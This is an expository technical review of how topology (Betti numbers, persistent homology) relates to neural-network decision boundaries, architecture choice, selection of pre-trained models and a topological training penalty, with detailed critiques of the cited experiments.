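An attacker might find the slit, since about 2% of the ring lies within 0.1 of it, and this share barely changes if the slit becomes a hundred times thinner. A small step from these inputs into the slit gives a wrong label, so they are genuine adversarial examples, unlike inputs near the ring's true edge, where the label should change. A network whose region is one piece with β1 = 0 can cover nearly all of the ring and exclude the hole in the middle only by leaving a slit somewhere. Guss and Salakhutdinov suggest something similar in a remark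 on related work, where they write that networks can bypass topological limits "at the cost of adversarial sets". Such slits are one of the few concrete ways topology could cause vulnerability, but Guss and Salakhutdinov report no attacks on their networks, so they leave open how often this happens.

The homology of a dataset is the same for every classifier trained on it, so homology alone cannot explain why one classifier is fragile and another robust. It becomes informative only when combined with a limit on what each architecture can express, and the experiments aimed to find that limit.

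### Training on discs and rings

Guss and Salakhutdinov used two-dimensional data so that they could compute the homology of a trained network's decision region directly instead of estimating it. Each dataset had 5,000 points, and the positive class was a collection of discs and rings. A disc adds one to β0, and a ring adds one to both β0 and β1. The Betti numbers (β0, β1) ranged from (1, 0) to (30, 30). The shapes in a dataset were similar in size, with a gap between the classes to make learning easier.

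Guss and Salakhutdinov trained ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers, starting each architecture from 100 random points. The first layer had between 1 and 500 units, and each later layer had as many units as the dataset had pieces. They focused on the first layer because each of its units splits the plane along a line, and the network builds the decision region from the resulting half-planes.

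They scored a trained network f on a dataset D, in each dimension p, by

min{β_p(f) / β_p(D), 1},

where β_p(f) is the Betti number of the network's positive region. If the data have four pieces and the region has three, the score is 0.75. A region with forty pieces scores 1, the same as a region with the correct four. The score is suited to asking whether a network is large enough, but it cannot register surplus pieces, which are the wrongly labelled pockets that matter most for adversarial examples.

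Networks failed abruptly when their width fell below a threshold that depended on the data. On a dataset of two discs, single-layer networks with 12 and 26 hidden units both learned the correct region. On a dataset of two discs and two rings, no single-layer network with 12 or fewer units did so from any initialization. On a dataset with β0 = 2 and β1 = 1, three-layer networks failed to converge when the first layer had fewer than four units. Guss and Salakhutdinov call the threshold width h_phase and describe the change as a topological phase transition. Networks at the threshold needed more training steps to reach 5% error as the Betti numbers increased, though for a fixed dataset wider networks needed fewer steps.

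They then estimated how likely each architecture was to express a given β0 after training. With one hidden layer, the largest β0 grew at least in proportion to the first layer's width h. From the results for two to four layers, they conjectured that the largest β0 grows at least as fast as h^ℓ with ℓ hidden layers. Loops were much harder to learn, especially for single-layer networks.

### The rule, and its test on real data

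From these experiments they derived a lower bound on the width a network needs:

h ≥ C · β1 · β0^(1/ℓ) + 2,

where C is a constant. To apply it to a real dataset, one computes the persistence diagram of each class, decides which features are real, and puts the resulting Betti numbers into the formula.

When a class has no loops (β1 = 0), the first term of the formula disappears and the bound is 2, whatever the value of β0. The bound is therefore the same for a class made of thirty separate discs as for a class made of one, although two hidden units can't enclose even a single disc. It is still true as a lower bound, but it doesn't help in choosing a network.

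Guss and Salakhutdinov tested the method on real data using binary classification problems from OpenML, a public repository: fri_c, balance-scale, banana, phoneme and delta_ailerons. They kept topological features whose lifetimes were more than two standard deviations from the mean. They then trained 100 networks for each architecture, with one to four layers and odd first-layer widths from 1 to 99. The lowest error was near zero at the predicted width in every training instance, including on datasets with more than two coordinates. They also mention failure cases in which the cut-off for counting a feature as real greatly changed the prediction.

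This is encouraging but weak evidence. Near-zero error at the predicted width shows that the width is sufficient, but the claim is that it is close to the smallest width that works. Guss and Salakhutdinov don't compare the prediction with a simpler rule, such as always starting with twenty units, so it is hard to tell how much the homology helped. They argue that mistakes do little harm, because an overestimate still gives a network that learns and an underestimate is probably a useful starting point for a search. That is reasonable for small networks, but it also means that a fairly inaccurate rule would look successful.

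They also measured the homology of image data, but did not use it to choose a network. They first compressed CIFAR-10 from 3,072 coordinates to three using local linear embedding, a method that tries to preserve each point's relation to its neighbours. A Vietoris-Rips complex on the "car" images had several short-lived loops and a large one that lasted from scale 0.625 to 0.82. They connected these loops with photographs of cars at different orientations. The calculation took about 13 minutes.

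There are two reasons for caution about this result. Guss and Salakhutdinov justify the compression by noting that an embedding with small enough error roughly preserves homology, but nothing guarantees that a reduction from thousands of coordinates to three is such an embedding. The reduction can create or destroy loops. They also report a sample of 1,000 points and a complex of 20,833,750 simplices, which is exactly the number of points, edges and triangles on 500 points. A sample of 1,000 points would give about 167 million, so the calculation probably used half the stated sample.

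### How depth multiplies pieces

The conjecture about h^ℓ is plausible because a deep network can fold its input space, so that whatever the last layers do to one part of the space they also do to every part folded onto it. An example with one input x needs only two ReLU units per fold. Let

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes on to 1, t(x) falls back to 0. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore folds in half, and each half stretches over the whole interval. Now add a last hidden layer of two units that computes

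g(y) = ¼ − ReLU(y − ½) − ReLU(½ − y),

which is positive when y is between ¼ and ¾.

Without a fold, the positive region is one interval. With one fold, t(x) is between ¼ and ¾ when x is between ⅛ and ⅜ or between ⅝ and ⅞, which makes two intervals. A second fold gives four and a third gives eight. The network with three folds has eight hidden units. A single-layer network would need at least 15. Eight separate intervals have 16 end points, and the score must cross zero at each one. Each straight piece of the score can cross zero only once, so the score needs at least 16 pieces, and each of the 15 bends between them takes one unit. For 1,024 intervals, the folding network has 22 hidden units and a single-layer network would need at least 2,047.

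The effect grows with the number of input coordinates, because each fold doubles the number of pieces once per coordinate. *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (Bianchini and Scarselli, 2014) illustrates this with a smooth fold of the square that replaces each coordinate x by 1 − 2x². If the original positive region is a disc, one fold gives 4 pieces, two give 16 and three give 64. The count includes only points with a strictly positive score, because neighbouring pieces touch at single points.

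Bianchini and Scarselli were the first to use Betti numbers to compare shallow and deep networks. For networks with smooth activation functions, they bounded the sum of the Betti numbers of the positive region. With n inputs and one hidden layer of h arctangent units, the sum grows at most like (n + h)^(n+2), which is polynomial in h. They also constructed deep networks with two units per layer whose positive region has at least 2^(l−1) + 1 pieces, where l is the number of hidden layers. Ten such layers, or 20 units, can produce 513 pieces.

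Their upper bounds for deep networks are much higher. For 20 hyperbolic tangent (tanh) units, the bound includes a factor of 2^190, or about 10^57. Bianchini and Scarselli could not prove a polynomial bound for a single hidden layer of tanh units, and they connect the difficulty to an unsolved problem about the number of solutions of polynomial systems. Ballester and colleagues conclude that these bounds are not tight and are hard to use in practice. Except for networks with a single input, the upper bounds apply only to the sum of the Betti numbers, so they give no separate limits for pieces and loops.

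Ergen and Grillo study each Betti number separately for ReLU networks, and their lower bound proves the conjecture of Guss and Salakhutdinov about β0. Their construction folds the unit cube repeatedly, then uses the last hidden layer to draw concentric rings, like a target, around one corner of the folded cube. Unfolding the cube copies the target to many places. With two inputs and two hidden layers of eight units, the targets are centred on six points, two inside the unit square and four on its edge. Each target has three rings, so the region has 18 pieces, and the six around the interior points are complete rings.

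The table below applies their formulas to networks with two inputs and hidden layers of eight units. It counts pieces of the region F ≤ 0 inside the unit square.

| Hidden layers | Units in total | Pieces in the construction | Upper bound for the same layers | Upper bound for the same units in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 1,369 | 137 |
| 3 | 24 | 216 | 50,653 | 301 |
| 4 | 32 | 3,168 | 1,874,161 | 529 |
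| 5 | 40 | 49,536 | 69,343,957 | 821 |

With five layers, the deep network can have about sixty times as many pieces as any single-layer network with the same number of units. The gap between the construction and the upper bound also widens with depth, from a factor of 76 to 1,400. By these bounds, two such layers might be enough for a dataset with 1,000 pieces, and four can certainly produce that many.

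The theorem supports the conjecture but undermines the rule derived from it. The rule is a lower bound on the required width, and deriving such a bound requires an upper limit on how many pieces a network of a given width can have. The conjecture gives a lower limit on that number, so it shows only that a certain width is enough. In Ergen and Grillo's construction, with two inputs and L hidden layers of equal width h, the number of pieces grows at least like h^(2L−1), which for L ≥ 2 is faster than the conjectured h^L. The width needed to express β0 pieces therefore grows no faster than β0^(1/(2L−1)), which for large β0 is below the rule's β0^(1/L).

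The later layers in Guss and Salakhutdinov's experiments were as wide as β0, which adds still more capacity. By Ergen and Grillo's formula, a first layer of eight units followed by a layer of width β0 can express β0 pieces, however large β0 is. If h_phase keeps rising with β0 in networks of two or more layers, the cause is probably that the networks are hard to train or that the pieces are hard to put in the right places. Guss and Salakhutdinov also proposed that the largest possible β1 approaches 2, the number of inputs, as depth increases. The smallest network in the table already has six complete rings, which refutes this if it is a claim about capacity.

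Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, gives explicit widths for any chosen Betti numbers, but for a different object, the shape formed by a network's outputs when the inputs fill a region without holes. One of the networks has two inputs, eight hidden units and three outputs. It sends everything outside a certain disc to the origin, which gathers the disc's edge into one point and closes the disc into a shape with the homology of a sphere. For connected shapes in general, each k-dimensional hole requires at most 3k + 2 hidden units and k + 1 outputs.

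These widths can't replace the rule for classifiers. The classifier in the folding example produces a single score, so its outputs always form an interval, which has one piece and no holes, but its positive region can have 1,024 pieces. Beshkov chose to study outputs partly because tasks such as predicting a number have no decision boundary. His theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but he cautions that gradient descent, the usual training method, may not find them.

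### What networks actually have

Capacity is a maximum over all possible weights. In *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, Marissa Masden instead measures the topology that ordinary weights produce, using an algorithm that computes the exact Betti numbers of a ReLU network's decision boundary. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its score is a linear function plus a constant. The algorithm finds the corners of these regions and records whether each unit's input is positive, negative or zero at each corner. Masden proves that, for almost all weights, this list determines how the regions fit together, and the algorithm can compute the boundary from it.

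She applied it to networks with two, three or four inputs and one or two hidden layers, generating 50 networks with random weights for each architecture. The table gives the average number of boundary pieces for some of these architectures.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Pieces running to infinity | Closed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 15, 15 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
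| 3 | 10, 10 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 1.84 | 0.04 |

The typical random boundary is a single sheet that runs to infinity. The boundaries of single-layer networks changed little with width and never had more than three sheets. Those of networks with two hidden layers varied more, with up to 5 sheets for two inputs, 7 for three and 12 for four, but one sheet was still the most common. Closed pieces, which surround a pocket, were rare and became rarer as the number of inputs increased. The 50 networks with four inputs and one layer of 15 units had only one closed piece among them.

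Ergen and Grillo prove that their complicated regions survive small changes to the weights, so the networks that produce them are not isolated cases. Masden's sample suggests that such networks still account for only a tiny share of all possible weights. But the networks she sampled were untrained, and training on complicated data presumably moves the weights towards more complicated boundaries. She shows one trained example, with three inputs and layers of 15 and 8 units, that learned to separate a torus from an annulus at its centre.

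Exact answers also matter to Masden for studying attacks, because sampling methods are most likely to get the topology wrong where the boundary is sharply curved, and she cites work that finds networks vulnerable to adversarial examples in the same places. However, exact methods become impractical well before networks reach a useful size. Her algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of hidden units but exponential in the number of inputs. Its first step considers every subset of first-layer units that has as many units as there are inputs. With 4 inputs and 15 first-layer units, there are 1,365 such subsets. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs and 1,000 first-layer units, there are about 10^225.

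A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the obstacle if it still has to enumerate the linear regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large family of counting problems thought to be intractable. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor. It may still be possible to compute a boundary's Betti numbers without counting regions, since a boundary with a simple shape can pass through many of them. No such shortcut is known for general networks, so in practice researchers estimate the Betti numbers from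 samples, with the difficulties described in the previous section.

Naitzat and colleagues measured how trained networks transform the data rather than measuring the decision boundary. In more than 10,000 experiments on simulated and real datasets, they estimated the Betti numbers of each class after every layer. They used only networks with perfect accuracy on the training set and a generalization error of about 0.01%. Each class nearly always ended as a single piece without holes, however complicated it was at the start. In one illustration, three red balls sit inside three cavities of a green ball. The green class has Betti numbers (1, 0, 3) and loses its cavities one at a time as the red balls merge.

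Early layers mostly changed the geometry of the data, and later layers changed its topology. In shallow networks, nearly all of the topological simplification happened in the last layers, while in deep networks it was spread more evenly. ReLU networks simplified the data faster than tanh networks. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so it can collapse a complicated part of the data to a point. Tanh is one-to-one and continuous, with a continuous inverse, so applying it to each coordinate can't change the data's Betti numbers in exact arithmetic. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the Betti number changes they saw in tanh networks to rounding, because a computer stores tanh of any large enough number as exactly 1.

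These findings fit the idea behind the architecture rule, that data with more complicated topology should need more layers to simplify. They also match the folding construction. A fold lays several pieces of a class on top of one another, so the number of pieces falls from layer to layer, while the class's region in the input space still contains them all.

We can learn little about vulnerability from these measurements. If every accurate network ends with each of the two classes in one piece, the final Betti numbers are the same for fragile and robust networks. The speed of simplification might distinguish them, but Naitzat and colleagues studied accuracy and depth and did not attack their networks.

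### Where the rule stands

The case for the rule is strongest when the data has few coordinates, two classes nearly touch, and one surrounds parts of the other. The boundary then has to follow the shape of the classes, and the experiments on discs and rings show that networks below a certain width do not learn to follow it. This does not prove that those networks cannot express the boundary. Even when 100 training runs all miss the correct topology, suitable weights may exist that none of them found, and the theorem of Guss and Salakhutdinov applies only if no such weights exist. The distinction may not matter to someone choosing a network, who needs one that trains. But it means that the rule is useful for its fit to training experiments, which covered two-dimensional data and fully connected ReLU networks.

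The case is much weaker for images. As with the three clusters described earlier, a simple boundary can separate complicated classes when there is empty space between them. Beshkov gives the example of two tori with a flat surface between them, which one linear unit can classify perfectly. Following the rule would still lead to a wider network, because the tori have loops. Guss and Salakhutdinov acknowledge that the true boundary may be topologically simple even when the classes are complex. They propose repeating the analysis with the homology of the boundary, using a method Varshney and Ramamurthy published in 2015. Ramamurthy and colleagues develop that approach with labeled complexes, but they use it to choose among existing networks.

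The rule seems to have influenced theory more than engineering. Ergen and Grillo took up its conjecture, and Masden and Beshkov cite the 2018 paper for the connection between architecture and topology, but none of them uses the rule to choose a network. In the survey by Ballester and colleagues, "model selection" means picking a pre-trained network from a collection, which they explain by the resources needed to train large models from scratch. None of these works reports using the rule on a large network, but they are mostly theoretical and so are poor evidence about what practitioners have tried. It is uncertain whether anyone has selected architectures this way at scale. In Guss and Salakhutdinov's largest published test, the first layer had at most 99 units, and they named convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, as a crucial next step.

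## Matching pre-trained classifiers to a dataset by topological complexity

Ramamurthy and colleagues designed their labeled complexes with people in mind who can't train a network but may be able to choose a pre-trained one. *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* describes a marketplace where a vendor offers a collection of pre-trained classifiers and a customer picks one, often without being able to run validation data through the candidates or change their settings. The paper proposes scoring the topological complexity of each classifier and of the customer's labeled data, then choosing a classifier whose score is close to the data's. Li and colleagues see a privacy advantage, since the vendor and customer could find a match without revealing much about the data or the model.

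### From a persistence diagram to one number

The score is a total lifetime, computed from the locally scaled labeled complex, which links images with different labels that lie close together relative to their surroundings. Ramamurthy and colleagues build this complex at a series of values of the scale κ, count its pieces (β0) and loops (β1) each time, and add up the counts. In the tests on plane figures, κ went from 0.5 to 1.5 in 100 steps. If the image experiments used the same steps, a loop that lasts from κ = 1 to κ = 1.2 adds 20 to the total.

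This number can be far from a count of the boundary's pieces and holes. In the earlier example of two sampled circles, one a tenth the size of the other, the complex consists of 16 separate edges until κ reaches 1, and these add 800 to the number over 50 steps. The edges then join into two closed bands. Over the other 50 steps, the two pieces add 100 and the two loops add another 100. The total is about 1,000, most of it from fragments that exist before either circle has formed.

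A high score therefore mostly means that the two classes come close to each other in many places. A person could have guessed most of the highest-scoring pairs without computing the scores. In MNIST, the scores in the 2018 preprint run from 162 for 0 against 1 up to 2,396 for 4 against 9, and the next highest pairs are 3 and 5, 5 and 8, 7 and 9, and 3 and 8. The highest score in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, belongs to pullovers against coats, and the highest in CIFAR-10 belongs to cats against dogs.

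### The marketplace experiment

Each of the three collections has ten classes, and so 45 pairs of classes. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one convolutional network on each pair, 135 in all. To score a network, they used the test images of its two classes, about 1,000 per class, with the labels the network gave them, and they scored each dataset using the true labels.

Their worked example treats 0 against 4 as a customer's new task. The task's score is 479, the sum of 388 for pieces and 91 for loops.

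| Network trained on | Score | Accuracy on 0 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 479 | 99.95% |
| 0 and 9 | 525 | 96.08% |
| 0 and 5 | 1,058 | 63.41% |

They then treated each of the 45 tasks in a collection as the new one. For each task, they found the five networks with the closest scores and the five with the farthest, and subtracted the farthest group's average accuracy from the closest group's. They did this with three versions of the score: pieces only, loops only, and their sum. In all three collections and for all three versions, the closest networks were more accurate on average.

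The result changed when they split the networks into those more complex than the data and those less complex. Among the more complex networks, those closest to the data in complexity still did better. Among the simpler ones, closeness made no significant difference on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST the networks with much lower scores than the data did slightly better than the closest ones. These results support a warning against networks more complex than the data, but they don't support matching a network's complexity to the data's. The preprint's conclusion has the direction reversed, since it describes the score as finding "the complexity level below which a pre-trained model will suffer".

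### The score depends on the labelled images alone

The preprint lists the scores of all 45 datasets and all 45 networks in each collection. Every network has the same score as the dataset it was trained on, for both pieces and loops.

Some agreement between a network's score and the data's is unavoidable, because the complex is built only from the images and their labels. If a network labels every test image correctly, the two calculations are identical. The 0-against-4 network is 99.95% accurate, or about one error in 2,000 images, so its score could hardly differ much from the data's.

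But near-perfect labelling can't explain the CIFAR-10 scores. Ramamurthy and colleagues report an average accuracy of 96.78% for the best networks, or about 64 errors in each set of 2,000 test images. A mislabelled image is usually surrounded by images of its true class, and because its label now differs from theirs, the complex gains new edges. Suppose the five nearest of these images are all at distance 8, and the fifth-nearest oppositely labelled image to each of them is at distance 10. The new edges then appear at κ = 8/√(8 × 10) ≈ 0.89, and a piece that lasts from there to κ = 1 adds about 11 to the total. Dozens of such errors are very unlikely to leave all 45 totals unchanged to the last digit in both dimensions.

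Most likely, either both calculations used the true labels or one set of tables is a copy of the other. A copying error would not necessarily affect the accuracy results. If both calculations used the true labels, the experiment compared datasets with datasets and never measured a trained network.

Even a correct calculation would give little information about the network. The complex joins points with opposite labels, so swapping the two labels on every image leaves it unchanged. A classifier that gets every image wrong therefore has the same score as one that gets every image right. A network's score also contains no information about images outside its own two classes. If 0s and 4s are equally common and both networks classify every 0 correctly, the accuracies in the example mean that the 0-against-9 network classifies about 92% of the 4s as 9s, while the 0-against-5 network classifies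 only about 27% of them as 5s. The customer should choose between the networks based on this difference, but neither was trained on 4s, and no 4s were among the images used to compute their scores.

The same limitation means the score cannot explain adversarial vulnerability. Two networks that give the same labels to the test images have the same score, even if one mislabels almost every image after a tiny change and the other resists such changes. Their boundaries may also be very different. Kienitz (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, confirms an earlier suggestion that robust training requires more complex decision boundaries than accurate training does. The extra complexity would leave the total lifetime unchanged unless it also changed the label of some test image. The score therefore fails the requirement from the first section that topology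 should predict which of several similarly accurate classifiers are vulnerable.

### Visual likeness and the same five networks

The 0-against-9 network might do well on 0 against 4 simply because 4s look like 9s. The scores support this, since 4 against 9 has the highest score of any pair of digits, which by this measure makes them the closest pair. If 4s and 9s occupy nearly the same part of image space, then 0s should be about as close to one as to the other, and the scores 479 and 525 should be similar. A network that puts 9s on one side of its boundary should also put most 4s there. The similarity between 4s and 9s would then cause both the similar scores and the high accuracy, without complexity having any effect on accuracy.

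Testing networks that have similar scores but were trained on other digits would separate the two explanations. Apart from the network trained on the task itself, the closest to 479 is the one for 6 against 9, with 388 + 121 = 509. The networks for 0 against 9, 1 against 2 (414) and 1 against 7 (400) come next, in that order. Three of the five closest networks were therefore trained on neither 0s nor 4s. Ramamurthy and colleagues don't report how accurate these three are on the task, although those results would show whether complexity matters.

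Applying the pre-trained networks also requires matching their labels to those of the new task, for example deciding whether a "6" from the 6-against-9 network counts as a 0 or as a 4. The preprint doesn't give a rule for this. If the smaller digit is always the first class, a 4-against-9 network that recognises every 4 gets all the 4s in the new task wrong, because 4 is the first class in its own task but the second in the new one. Reversing the convention would turn an accuracy of 10% into 90%, so the choice could greatly affect the averages.

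The aggregate comparison may also overstate the benefit of closeness, because the preprint does not mention excluding networks trained on the customer's own task from the groups of five. The closest network in the worked example is one of these, and given the identical scores, each would be at distance zero from its own dataset. If the other four networks in a group only guessed, with 50% accuracy, including one network at 99.6% would raise the group's average to about 60%. Closeness would then appear to add ten percentage points of accuracy even if the score were useless for choosing among networks trained on other tasks.

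The comparison restricted to more complex networks probably avoids this, since a network with exactly the data's score is not more complex than the data, but it also relies on few networks. With the summed scores on MNIST, the five most complex networks are those for 4 against 9, 3 against 5, 5 against 8, 7 against 9, and 3 against 8. They are the five farthest networks overall for 32 of the 45 tasks, and the five farthest among the more complex networks for 40 tasks. On MNIST, the experiment therefore mostly shows that these five networks do badly on other digits. The 45 differences in accuracy are also not independent, because the tasks share ten digits and draw on the same networks. The 95% confidence intervals are too narrow if they treat these differences as independent.

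A plausible reason these five networks do badly is that telling a 4 from a 9 depends on small details, such as whether the top of the digit is closed, and these details may not separate a 0 from a 4. A network that tells 0s from 1s can rely on coarser properties that are useful for more tasks. This would also explain why simpler networks did no worse than well-matched ones. Ramamurthy and colleagues don't compare matching with always choosing the simplest network. Their results suggest that choosing the simplest would do about as well when no network trained on the task is for sale.

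A better test would exclude every network that shares a digit with the new task, leaving 28 of the 45, and fix the label convention in advance. It could then check whether closeness in score still predicts accuracy, and whether it predicts accuracy better than the average distance between the two tasks' images does.

### Selection by whole persistence diagrams

Li and colleagues tested a related method in 2020. They used the bottleneck distance between persistence diagrams instead of total lifetime, and trained all the candidate classifiers on the customer's own task. They used the same three real tasks as in their labelling experiment: banknotes, 1s against 8s, and cars against ships. For each task, they trained four families of classifier on 100 or 200 examples: k-nearest neighbours with k from 1 to 29, support vector machines with polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 14, neural networks with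 one to six layers, and decision trees with depths up to 27.

They then labelled 15% of a pool of further examples and computed the loop diagram of the labelled ones. They also computed a diagram for each classifier from the test inputs and its predictions. Within each family, they selected the classifier whose diagram was closest to that of the labelled examples. Alternatively, they averaged this classifier's output probabilities with those of the classifier that had the lowest error on the labelled examples.

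The table gives test error for both methods. The ranges cover four ways of choosing which examples to label: at random, or by their path-halving algorithm on three different graphs.

| Task | Family | Chosen by topology alone | Averaged with the validation choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Nearest neighbours | 3.5–10.7% | 1.5–1.8% |
| | Support vector machine | 8.4–37.5% | 2.6% |
| | Neural network | 10.6–43.2% | 0.4–1.3% |
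| | Decision tree | 16.1–20.0% | 7.3–7.7% |
| 1 against 8 | Nearest neighbours | 1.0–1.3% | 1.0–1.2% |
| | Support vector machine | 1.4–1.6% | 1.2% |
| | Neural network | 1.5–3.9% | 1.0–1.3% |
| | Decision tree | 3.3–3.9% | 2.7–2.9% |
| Car against ship | Nearest neighbours | 30.7–32.0% | 29.1–29.9% |
| | Support vector machine | 40.1–46.8% | 26.7–28.6% |
| | Neural network | 30.6–31.9% | 25.6–26.5% |
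| | Decision tree | 36.3% | 31.4–32.2% |

Choosing a network by topology alone worked poorly on the banknotes. In the worst case, the chosen network had 43% error, not much better than chance, although averaging it with the one chosen by validation gave an error below 1%. Choosing by topology alone seems to work on the digits, but the errors there are all low and may be low for nearly every classifier in the family.

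Li and colleagues don't report the error of the validation choice alone, so readers can't tell whether averaging in the topological choice helped or hurt. They also omit the best and average errors in each family, which readers need to judge whether choosing by topology did better than choosing at random. A random choice has a fair chance of success in a family of six neural networks.

Their results on the banknotes suggest that the validation choice largely determines the average of the two classifiers. For support vector machines, the averaged error is 2.59% under all four labelling methods, although the error of the topological choice ranges from 8.4% to 37.5%. Li and colleagues also repeated the selection with diagrams of connected pieces. This cut the error of the topologically chosen neural networks on the banknotes from 11–43% to 2–7%, yet 15 of the 16 averaged errors for that task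 stayed the same to four decimal places.

On the digits, the diagrams of pieces did worse than the diagrams of loops, with neural network errors of 3–11% compared with 1.5–4%. Li and colleagues had preferred loops because they thought the earlier marketplace results favoured them. Their own results give no general reason to prefer either, and a customer could not know in advance which to use.

The topological choice may have been worse because the data's diagram and the classifiers' diagrams came from different samples. The data's diagram came from about 190 labelled banknotes or 300 labelled images, while each classifier's came from the full test set of about 1,270 banknotes or 2,000 images. The path-halving algorithm is also designed to pick examples near the boundary, so the samples differ in composition as well as size. Li and colleagues note that selection can become unstable as labelling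 continues, because the algorithm runs out of informative examples and moves on to noisy ones.

For the banknotes, the labelled pool and the test set were the same data, which makes any method that uses the labels to measure error look better than it is. Li and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because only the labelling strategy differs between the rows. That is true for their question of whether choosing examples carefully beats labelling them at random, but the figures aren't a fair test of topology against validation error. The customer in this experiment also already has the labels needed to compute validation error directly.

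### Later use

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the marketplace experiment. The nearest thing to a follow-up is the selection test by Li and colleagues, but Ramamurthy is an author of both papers. There also seem to be no reports of a real marketplace that lists topological scores with its models.

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (2021), by a different Li, takes up the same problem with other tools, studying how to rank pre-trained networks for a new task with little computation. One method freezes each network, uses it to extract features from the new data, and checks how well a linear classifier separates them. Another trains each network briefly on the new task and measures its validation error, and a third estimates the mutual information between the new labels and the network's features. All three can detect how a 0-against-5 network responds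 to a 4 because they run the customer's images through the network, which the marketplace of Ramamurthy and colleagues often rules out.

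## Penalising small pieces of the boundary during training

If boundary topology causes adversarial vulnerability, changing the topology should change the vulnerability. The work described so far only measures topology. In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2019) add a penalty to the training objective that discourages extra pieces of the decision boundary. They wanted to reduce overfitting, where a classifier fits the noise in its training examples, so they measured test accuracy and ran no attacks.

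### The height of a piece

The classifier has two labels and a single score f, a smooth function on a cube of inputs. If we picture f as the height of a landscape, the boundary f = 0 is the shoreline at sea level. A pocket of the negative class is a basin below sea level surrounded by land, and its shore is a separate piece of the boundary.

One way to remove this piece is to fill the basin by raising f at its deepest point to zero. The other is to cut a channel through the lowest pass to the rest of the water by lowering f at the pass to zero. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a basin 0.55 deep whose lowest pass is 0.21 high, so cutting the channel requires the smaller change in f, 0.21. A second basin looks about the same size on a map, but it is 0.9 deep and its pass is 0.83 high, so removing it requires a change of 0.83.

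Persistent homology generalises this, using the value of f instead of a distance scale. As t rises, pieces of the level set f = t appear and disappear at critical points of f (its peaks, low points and passes). A piece of the boundary appears at some value b ≤ 0 and disappears at some d ≥ 0. Its height is min(|b|, |d|), the smallest change to f that removes it. Chen and colleagues call this height the piece's "robustness", but it measures changes to f rather than to the input, which is what adversarial robustness concerns.

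The penalty is the sum of the squared heights of all pieces except the highest, which is left out because a classifier needs some boundary. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ chosen by cross-validation.

### A function with two bumps

Let f be a piecewise linear function on 0 ≤ x ≤ 3.2 with slopes of +1 and −1. It falls from 1 at x = 0 to −0.6 at x = 1.6, rises to 0.1 at x = 2.3, and falls to −0.8 at x = 3.2. It has a large positive bump from 0 to 1 and a tiny one from 2.2 to 2.4, so the boundary, where f = 0, consists of the points 1, 2.2 and 2.4.

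The heights are found by lowering a threshold t and following the regions where f ≥ t. The large bump appears at t = 1 and the tiny one at t = 0.1, and they merge at t = −0.6. The tiny bump therefore has the pair (0.1, −0.6) and a height of 0.1. Raising t and following the regions where f ≤ t gives the same pair again, because a bump on a line has two ends and each is a boundary piece. The third piece pairs the overall minimum, −0.8, with the overall maximum, 1, and has a height of 0.8. The penalty leaves it out, so the total is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In two or more dimensions, an isolated bump has a single closed boundary and counts once.

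### From the penalty to the weights

Suppose p is the critical point that sets a piece's height. The derivative of the squared height with respect to the weights w is then

2f(p) · ∂f(p)/∂w.

This is the gradient of a squared error at p with a target of zero. The penalty therefore acts like an extra training example at the critical point, pulling the score there towards zero.

The pull is proportional to the height, so it is ten times weaker on a piece of height 0.01 than on one of height 0.1. If nothing else acted on the piece, small gradient steps would shrink its height by a constant fraction each time and never bring it to zero. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty without the squares, as a sum of min(|b|, |d|). The pull is then the same at every height and can remove a small piece in finitely many steps. The squared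 version pulls harder on tall pieces than on small ones, although tall pieces usually have more training examples supporting them.

Nobody can find all the critical points of a realistic f, so Chen and colleagues evaluate f at the vertices of a graph and interpolate along its edges. For two-dimensional data, the graph is a grid of 300 × 300 vertices. The algorithm sorts the vertices by score, adds them one at a time, and records a pair whenever two connected groups merge. For almost every f interpolated this way, a small enough change to f leaves the order of the scores, and hence the pairs, unchanged, so the penalty has a gradient.

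A grid is infeasible in high dimension, so the vertices are the training examples, each joined to its three nearest neighbours. The penalty therefore misses any pocket that contains no training example. If the function above had training examples at 0.5, 1.6, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.2, their scores would be 0.5, −0.6, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.8. The graph would have one positive region, and the penalty would be zero. An attacker looks for wrong labels close to training examples rather than at them, so the penalty would miss many of the pockets that matter for attacks.

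### Accuracy and label noise

Chen and colleagues applied the penalty to kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. They compared it with the same model under ordinary penalties on the size of the function, nearest neighbours, linear logistic regression, a support vector machine, and two methods that penalise the boundary's geometry. They divided each dataset into six parts, tested on each part in turn, and tuned all settings on the other five.

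The table gives test error in percent. The "moons" are two interleaved crescents, and the noise level is the share of training labels that Chen and colleagues changed at random.

| Dataset (examples, features) | Best of the other five methods | Kernel logistic regression | With topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs (500, 5) | 7.41 | 7.80 | 7.20 |
| Moons (500, 2) | 19.00 | 18.83 | 18.63 |
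| Moons (1,000, 2), no label noise | 17.90 | 17.80 | 17.60 |
| Moons, 5% noise | 19.29 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
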